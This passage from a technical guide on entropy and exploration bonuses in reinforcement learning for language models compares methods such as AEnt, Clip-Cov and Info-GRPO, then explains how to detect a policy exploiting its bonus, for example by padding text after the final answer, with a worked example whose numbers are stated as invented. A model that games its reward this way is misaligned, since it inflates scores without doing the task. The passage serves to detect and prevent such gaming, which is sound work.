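| v5 | Covariance-based clipping | Fluctuated less and less, then declined slowly from 0.73 towards 0.64 |

Verma concludes that a fixed entropy bonus has no stable setting. The pressure towards low entropy changes during training, so a weight that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. This agrees with Shen's observations, but two weights are not enough to show that every fixed weight fails. Verma also gives two different accounts of v3, a return of the collapse in the main text and a slower explosion in an appendix.

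### Over-exploration without a bonus

Entropy can explode even when the objective does not reward it. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which raises the upper limit on token updates to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and volatile, and accuracy stopped improving.

The high entropy did not mean that the model was still trying different ideas, because a policy can have high entropy when it varies only the wording of a familiar template. Early in training, the tokens with the highest entropy included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a change of approach. By step 80 the model was relying on stock words such as "so" and "let".

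Wu and colleagues separated the responses by the sign of their advantage and found that those with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise in entropy. A formula in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. It estimates how updating one token changes the entropy at that position. The direction of the change depends on whether the answer was right and whether the token's surprisal is below or above the entropy.

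| Token | In a right answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common (surprisal below the entropy) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare (surprisal above the entropy) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

When training penalises a common token, the probability that token loses is spread over all the others. Common tokens make up most of any response, so penalties mostly raise entropy and reinforcement mostly lowers it. On a hard problem most answers are wrong, so most updates are penalties.

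This also suggests how a run with an entropy bonus could move past the point where noise stops being beneficial. Penalties for wrong answers flatten the distribution on their own, and the bonus then has a stronger effect on whatever probability has reached the tail. The experiments don't test this combination directly.

### Restricting the bonus and adjusting its weight

Shen's AEnt still rewards randomness, but it changes both how it calculates entropy and the weight of the bonus. At each position, it drops the least probable tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the result. The policy then gains no bonus by giving probability to the dropped tokens.

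In the main experiments, AEnt drops 33% or 25% of the tokens. If these are shares of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, more than 100,000 tokens remain even at the higher setting, and the maximum entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. Most of the tail would still count toward the bonus, so this restriction is much looser than the one in the tail test by Hu and colleagues.

AEnt also adjusts the weight after each step to keep the entropy within a chosen range:

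new weight = old weight + rate × (shortfall below the range) − rate × (excess above it)

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen used an entropy range of 0.15 to 0.24 nats, a starting weight of 0.002 and a rate of 0.002. If entropy rises to 0.44, which is 0.20 above the range, the weight falls by 0.0004, from 0.002 to 0.0016. If entropy falls to 0.05, the weight rises by 0.0002. Shen also kept the weight between 0.0006 and 0.009, so the bonus never disappeared.

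AEnt improved on plain GRPO by 1.8 and 2.8 points in the two settings. It reached GRPO's best score in 35 hours of GPU time instead of 57 in one setting, and in 186 instead of 237 in the other. These comparisons use each method's checkpoint with the highest test score, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

In a separate comparison, a constant weight gave similar scores, so the adjustable weight does not explain the gain in accuracy. With the constant weight, however, entropy exploded midway through training and the model wrote longer responses that repeated the same reasoning. The adjustable weight kept both entropy and response length under control.

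### Moving entropy into the advantage

Cheng and colleagues instead add a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. Training treats this term as a constant and computes no gradient through it, so the term doesn't directly push the policy to flatten its next-token distribution or raise the probability of tokens in the tail.

If training averaged over every possible draw, an uncapped term would favour no token, because every option would get the same bonus. The method's average effect therefore comes from the cap, which allows larger bonuses for tokens with larger advantages. In any one batch, the effect also depends on which tokens are sampled.

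On Qwen2.5-7B, the usual entropy bonus produced a spike after step 1,500, while the term in the advantage did not. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 33.4% with plain GRPO, 34.3% with the usual bonus and 35.2% with the term in the advantage. The newer method does not always do better, however: on AIME 2024 it scored 12.6%, against 16.0% for the usual bonus.

By step 2,000, entropy was 0.17 with the term in the advantage and 0.34 without it. Hao and colleagues similarly found that once entropy had begun to decline in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it fell faster with this method than with plain GRPO. Their explanation is that updates change entropy most where it is already high, and the method makes those updates larger. The term is therefore not a reliable way to stop entropy collapse, even if it improves accuracy.

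### Changing which answers training learns from

Ordinary updates raise or lower entropy, so a trainer can also control it by changing those updates, without rewarding randomness. Wu and colleagues replace the mean in GRPO's advantage with a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the rewards do not exceed. When rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, their usual setting makes the quantile 0 if at most 60% of the answers are right and 1 otherwise.

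| Right answers in a group of four | Ordinary GRPO, right / wrong | Quantile baseline, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.31 / 0 |
| Two | +1 / −1 | +2 / 0 |
| Three | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / −2.31 |

On harder problems, the model learns only from correct answers, so training no longer applies the penalties that raise entropy. On easier problems, it learns only from the remaining mistakes, so training no longer lowers entropy by reinforcing answers that are already common. About 80% of responses have an advantage of zero and don't affect the update.

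This change stabilised entropy on Qwen3-8B-Base. Pass@1 rose from 39.7% to 48.2% on AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 34.9% on AIME 2025. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.6%, so the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Removing only the penalties on harder problems worked nearly as well as the full method, which supports the researchers' view that those penalties caused the over-exploration.

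A quantile baseline does not stop small exploration bonuses from producing large advantages in groups where every answer is wrong. For four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the baseline is 0.04 and the advantages are about −0.89, 0, +0.89 and +1.79. The most novel wrong answer is reinforced more strongly than under ordinary GRPO, where its advantage is +1.34.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Darling's) introduces Entrocraft, which also selects answers but bases the choice on the current entropy. While entropy is within a target range, Entrocraft leaves the training batch alone. If entropy is too high, it drops answers with negative advantages. If entropy is too low, it drops answers with positive advantages, so the policy learns only from its mistakes until entropy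 recovers.

The trainer can schedule the target range over the run, like a learning rate. Li and colleagues compared several schedules, and a linear decline from a high entropy to a slightly lower one worked best. This is compatible with the weak result for a linear decline in CDE, because that schedule lowered the weight of a surprisal bonus to zero, while Entrocraft sets the entropy itself and keeps some randomness until the end.

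With Entrocraft, a four-billion-parameter model outperformed an eight-billion-parameter one trained without it. Pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than with the baseline, and performance kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off. As with plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

### Clipping the tokens that drive the collapse

Covariance-based clipping, or Clip-Cov, works on individual tokens. Verma's v5 run used it and set the entropy bonus to zero. For each token in a batch, the method calculates

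(probability − mean probability) × (advantage − mean advantage)

A high value means that training is about to reinforce an already common token or suppress a rare one, both of which lower entropy. The method excludes a small fraction of the tokens with high values from the update, so they don't contribute to the collapse. The fraction in v5 was 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a batch of a million.

Entropy stayed in a workable range for at least 750 steps, but v5 also used a reward that credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct, so the run doesn't show how much of its success came from Clip-Cov. v5's accuracy is also uncertain. The agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, but when Verma retested it on 500 questions, one evaluation gave 44.0% and another gave 55.6%.

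The covariance theory behind Clip-Cov is also open to doubt. Hao and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in entropy during GRPO training of three models. The theory's predictions correlated with the actual changes at between 0 and 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. Covariance could still help identify a few harmful tokens even if it predicts the overall change poorly. Their alternative, STEER, uses their formula to give less weight to tokens whose updates would change entropy too much.

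In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, Clip-Cov scored 2.7 points higher than the raised update limit on AIME 2024 but 4.7 points lower on the easier AMC23. Adding the quantile baseline to Clip-Cov raised pass@1 on all three of their tests, so Clip-Cov doesn't make the baseline redundant.

Stable entropy doesn't guarantee learning. Verma later used Clip-Cov to train Qwen3-14B to fix software bugs. Without it, entropy had fallen from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. The last run in that series remained stable for 146 steps, but the model did not improve, apparently because the tasks were too hard for it.

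### Variety between seeds

Hu and colleagues try to separate useful variety from token-level noise. Their method, Info-GRPO, samples 16 responses to each problem. Eight come from the ordinary prompt. The other eight come from a prompt with an added line that tells the model to choose a random seed, which is a number from 1 to 10. The objective is

GRPO objective + 0.005 × (0.5 × entropy without a seed − entropy with a seed)

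The method still pays for randomness on the ordinary prompt, but it charges twice as much for randomness when the prompt contains a seed.

The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about a response from its seed. Suppose each of the ten seeds always leads to a different solution. The choice of solution has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, when the seed is unknown and 0 when it is known, so the mutual information is 2.3 nats. If the model writes random tokens whatever the seed, knowing the seed doesn't help predict them, and the mutual information is 0. A policy can therefore raise mutual information by using different methods for different seeds, but not by adding the same noise for every seed.

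Info-GRPO's actual objective instead measures the first entropy on prompts without a seed, because users will not supply one, and gives that entropy half the weight. If noise adds 1 nat to both entropies, the part in brackets changes by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the policy loses reward. The model could in principle still gain reward by writing noise only when there is no seed, but this is probably difficult because the two prompts are almost the same and the model processes both with the same parameters.

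The results depended on how the two entropies were weighted. With equal weights, training became unstable, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 52.5%, compared with 62.1% at half weight and 57.9% for GRPO. With a twentieth of the weight on the first entropy, accuracy was 58.3%.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Info-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 41.4 |
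| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.7 | 61.6 |

The method barely helped Qwen2.5-7B. On AIME 2025, the model's responses were more varied with this method than with any other, but they were not the most accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model could not produce enough valid solutions for variety to help.

Adding seeds to ordinary GRPO without the entropy terms lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%. With the full method, responses to different seeds differed more in meaning than responses to the same seed, so the model did learn to use the seeds. But entropy also fell faster than with GRPO, and the penalty on randomness might account for much of the gain by itself. Training with the same seed in every prompt would test this, but the researchers only identify this comparison and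 did not run it.

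## Checking a training run for an exploited bonus

The total reward can rise because the answers are getting better or because the model is collecting more of the bonus. A trainer can usually tell which by recording a few extra figures, most of which take almost no effort to record.

### Log the task reward and the bonus separately

A combined reward can look healthy while accuracy falls, as it did in one run of Verma's search agent. The reward added a score for correct answers to a reward for relying on the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. The training reward held at about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting responses off and doubled it, but the collapse happened again. None of the extra terms was an exploration bonus, but the agent could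 score well on them without answering correctly, as it can with an ungated bonus.

Under GRPO, separate averages are not enough, because normalisation can amplify a small bonus. The trainer should also calculate the advantages with and without the bonus and log the average size of the difference. For the four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.02 to 0.08, the bonuses average only 0.05 but change the advantages by about 0.9 on average. The trainer should also log the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since the bonus determines the whole update in those groups.

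### Compare right and wrong answers

The next step is to compare the bonus and the perplexity between correct and incorrect responses. Dai and colleagues plotted the average perplexity of each group at every training step. Correct responses began with lower perplexity. Under plain GRPO this gap shrank to nothing, which they call calibration collapse. The surprisal bonus preserved the gap.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It matters because some systems sample several answers and choose the one the model is most confident in, which works only if confidence tracks correctness. Dai and colleagues suspect the collapse in calibration comes from rewarding only the final answer. They credit the bonus with suppressing confident mistakes, as their theorem predicts.

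Another 2025 experiment links the effect to entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After GRPO, both were higher and the gap between them was narrower. They also trained the model with an entropy term at weights of −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. Overconfidence was worst with the negative weight, which speeds up entropy collapse, and mildest with the largest positive weight. Because they set the weight themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated runs. But it comes from one model, and the entropy term might affect calibration other than through entropy collapse.

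Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same tendency in Qwen3-8B. During GRPO training, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. To compute this error, answers are sorted into bins by confidence. In each bin where confidence exceeds accuracy, the gap between the two is multiplied by the bin's share of the answers, and the results are added up. For example, if 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.95, the other 40 have a confidence of 0.5, and 60% of each group are right, only the first group counts and the error is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.21.

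A reward for accuracy alone allows the policy to put all its probability on a single correct response but doesn't require it, because a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses is also optimal. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this reward drives the policy to a single response, which overstates the result. Their method trains the model to state its confidence and rewards that statement separately. It matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the overall calibration error from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128, so a trainer who only wants better calibration doesn't need an exploration bonus.

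If the model is exploiting the bonus, the perplexity plot should change in a way that depends on which answers can earn the bonus. If wrong answers can earn it, their perplexity should climb while that of right answers stays low. The widening gap could be mistaken for excellent calibration, so the trainer has to check the level of each line as well as the distance between them.

With a quality gate, training reinforces padding only in right answers. But the model often can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the padding should spread to both. Perplexity would then rise for right and wrong answers alike, and the gap between them might close at a high perplexity, whereas in calibration collapse it closes at a low one.

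The plot is easier to trust if it compares right and wrong answers to the same prompt. As training goes on, the remaining wrong answers come increasingly from hard problems, which can change the gap even if the model's confidence on any given problem stays the same. The trainer should also compute the gap from the whole reasoning, not just the token that states the answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, in reasoning sampled from Qwen3 models, this token almost always had a probability close to 1, whether or not the decision was correct.

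### Count what the task reward ignores

A program that checks only the final answer gives padded and concise solutions the same score, so the trainer has to measure padding separately. The useful measurements are response length, the number of tokens after the final answer, the share of responses that switch language, and entropy. Response length alone would have been enough to identify the failed versions of DIVER, whose responses became far longer when wrong answers could earn the bonus.

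Deng and colleagues describe simple ways to detect several defects. They count a response as a format violation if it has no marker enclosing a final answer, or more than one. They find Chinese characters with a pattern search, which would miss a switch from English to French, and they use a separate language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to flag garbled or repetitive text. All these defects became rarer early in an ordinary GRPO run. A bonus run should therefore show a similar fall, and even a level defect rate may be a bad sign.

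They also tested what happens when training favours surprising text. They multiplied each response's advantage by

1 + α × w

where w is the response's log-perplexity, standardised among the responses to the same prompt, and α sets the strength. In a second run, they used 1 − α × w, which favours predictable responses. About 7% of test responses had quality problems in the first run, against about 3% in the second. The first run also had much higher entropy and lower accuracy.

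This formula is not quite an exploration bonus, because wrong answers have a negative advantage and it therefore penalises a surprising mistake more heavily than a familiar one. It rewards surprise only in correct answers, much as a quality gate would, yet text quality still suffered. The 7% is hard to interpret alone, though, because the second run may have improved on ordinary training.

### Watch for changes in behaviour before the reward falls

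Verma reports that the number of turns the search agent took per question spiked before several failures. The spike came about 15 steps before the reward fell, early enough to save a checkpoint and intervene. As a rule of thumb, Verma treats more than 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one author's four small runs with a four-billion-parameter model, and one run stopped when it ran out of memory. The book gives no lead time for any individual run. Verma blames the failures on normalising each part of the reward separately, so they don't show how an exploited exploration bonus develops.

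The idea is still easy to try. A model that answers a mathematics problem in one response has no turns to count, but the length of the response and the amount of text after the answer might be measured instead. Longer reasoning can also be a sign of progress, so a sensible alarm would compare these measurements with those from a run without the bonus at the same training step.

### Read the responses

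Someone should regularly read the responses with the highest bonuses, because averages can't reveal an exploit that nobody thought to measure. They should read right and wrong answers separately, since the strangest wrong answers may otherwise crowd out the padded right ones. If a gate excludes wrong answers from the bonus, groups in which every answer is right deserve particular attention.

The responses with the highest bonuses show which exploits the model has found, but estimating how often it uses them requires a random sample. If 5% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

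It helps to store every response with its task reward, bonus, length and defects. Verma kept a similar record for the search agent, including its queries and the type of each failure. On one set of questions, the record showed that many errors came from imprecise final answers after successful searches, which an accuracy score could not have revealed.

### Use a judge that played no part in the reward

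The trainer should then test the model on prompts that were not used in training, and have a different judge score the responses. If a reward model scored responses during training, the policy may have learned to exploit its errors, and the same reward model will repeat those errors in the test. The new judge should see the whole response without knowing which run produced it, and should rate the reasoning and relevance as well as the final answer. If the new judge is a model related to the old one, it may make the same errors, so people should check a sample of its ratings.

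A rise in the rewarded diversity score shows only that the policy responded to the bonus. Training pushes the score up whether the policy finds new methods or learns to inflate the measure, so the rise isn't evidence that the bonus worked.

When the bonus is average surprisal, entropy is a poor measure of whether the bonus helps, because the bonus rewards almost the same quantity. At a temperature of 1, the average surprisal of the sampled tokens equals the policy's average entropy, apart from sampling noise. Dai and colleagues find that their bonus slows entropy collapse, which confirms that it affected the policy, but their accuracy results are much better evidence that the effect was useful.

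A second diversity measure helps only if the exploit doesn't raise it too. Adding an unrelated problem after the answer increases both embedding distance and the number of different 4-grams, so both measures could rise even if the solutions are no more varied. A more reliable check would be to remove everything after the answer and count the distinct solution methods that lead to correct answers.

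### Design a fair comparison

These checks can show that a model exploited its bonus. To show that the bonus helped, the trainer needs at least three kinds of run: one with no bonus, one with the bonus but no cap or gate, and one with the full method. Only a comparison with the second run can show whether the cap or gate matters, because the full method might beat the run with no bonus even if the cap or gate did nothing. If the full method also penalises long responses or uses a different critic, the other runs should too.

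Every run needs the same sampling budget, counted in generated tokens as well as responses, because a method that produces longer answers uses more computation. The tuning budget also has to match. If the trainer tries ten bonus weights and reports the best result, comparing it with a single run without a bonus favors the bonus. Every run also needs the same number of updates per batch. Jin and colleagues found that more updates changed entropy faster and raised the training reward, but improved average accuracy on their mathematics tests by less than one point and lowered pass@64.

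One run of each kind is rarely enough, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can end several points apart. Verma gives the usual estimate of how many runs each method needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method and Δ is the true difference to be detected. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With Verma's σ of about 5 points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method and a gain of 2 points takes about 98. CDE's gain of 2.4 points would take 68. If σ were only 1 point, which is possible for an average over several benchmarks, three would do. Few papers on exploration bonuses report σ, so it is often impossible to say which case applies.

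A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

The results should include both pass@1 (first-try accuracy) and pass@k (the success rate over k attempts), because a bonus can move them in different directions. Under DQO's harshest setting, pass@1 fell by 13 points while pass@10 hardly changed. In Verma, pass@1 rose by about two points after reinforcement learning, while pass@64 fell by about three. The trainer should decide which measure matters most before seeing the results, since it is easy to favor whichever looks better afterwards.

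Retesting the model at a lower temperature can help distinguish over-exploration from learned padding. A policy that over-explores should be right more often when sampling favours its most likely tokens. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the padding will probably remain.

### From symptom to next step

The causes in the table are likely, not certain, and each next step includes a way to test the diagnosis or limit the damage.

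| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward and bonus rise, but held-out accuracy does not | The model is exploiting the bonus | Read the responses with the highest bonuses |
| Perplexity of wrong answers climbs far above that of right ones | Strange wrong answers earn the bonus | Add a quality gate and resume from an earlier checkpoint |
| Perplexity of right and wrong answers rises together, with more text after the answer | The model pads its answers | Measure novelty only up to the answer, or rate the whole response |
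| Responses grow much longer without becoming more accurate | The novelty measure rewards length or repetition | Recalculate the bonus without repeated text, then change the measure |
| The average bonus is small but changes the advantages a great deal | Normalisation amplifies it in uniform groups | Drop those groups or stop dividing by the standard deviation |
| Entropy stays high, the text is sensible, and accuracy improves at a lower temperature | Over-exploration | Reduce the bonus or end it |
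| Entropy climbs steeply and the text becomes incoherent | Entropy explosion | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the weight of any entropy bonus |
| Perplexity of right and wrong answers falls to the same low level, and pass@k stagnates | Calibration collapse and lost variety | Try a stronger bonus or a higher limit on token updates |

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A small model trains on school word problems, and a program checks its final answers. Right answers earn a task reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.3 times their average surprisal. Wrong answers earn nothing. A second run has no bonus but is otherwise the same.

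| Measure | Bonus, step 100 | Bonus, step 300 | No bonus, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in training | 62% | 81% | 82% |
| Average bonus over all answers | 0.04 | 0.12 | none |
| Groups with only right answers | 18% | 47% | 48% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Average surprisal, right answers | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Average surprisal, wrong answers | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
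| Average surprisal, right answers up to the final answer | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Length of right answers (tokens) | 310 | 455 | 305 |
| Tokens after the final answer, right answers | 5 | 140 | 5 |
| Held-out pass@1 | not tested | 74% | 75% |
| Held-out pass@16 | not tested | 90% | 90% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the total reward in the bonus run rises from 0.66 to 0.93, mostly because the model gets more answers right. Entropy is nearly five times as high as in the run without a bonus, so the bonus seems to have prevented entropy collapse, but accuracy and pass@16 are no better than without it.

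The surprisal figures show why. Up to the final answer, the solutions are almost as predictable as those of the model trained without a bonus. Nearly all the extra surprisal comes from the 140 tokens after the answer, which average about 1.3 nats each. Deleting those tokens and recalculating the bonus lowers it from 0.144 to 0.036 per right answer, so three quarters of the bonus was for padding. Wrong answers have become just as surprising, although they receive no bonus, which suggests that the model now pads every response. Reading the 20 responses with the highest bonuses should show whether the model is exploiting the bonus.

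A stricter gate would not help, because the padded answers are correct. Lowering the bonus's weight would also do little in the 47% of groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO would scale the differences back up. The trainer should return to the checkpoint from step 100, when the model hardly padded its answers, and calculate the bonus only on the text up to the final answer. If surprisal before the answer then rises while held-out accuracy stays at about 75%, the model has probably moved its padding to before the answer, and it would be better to drop the bonus.
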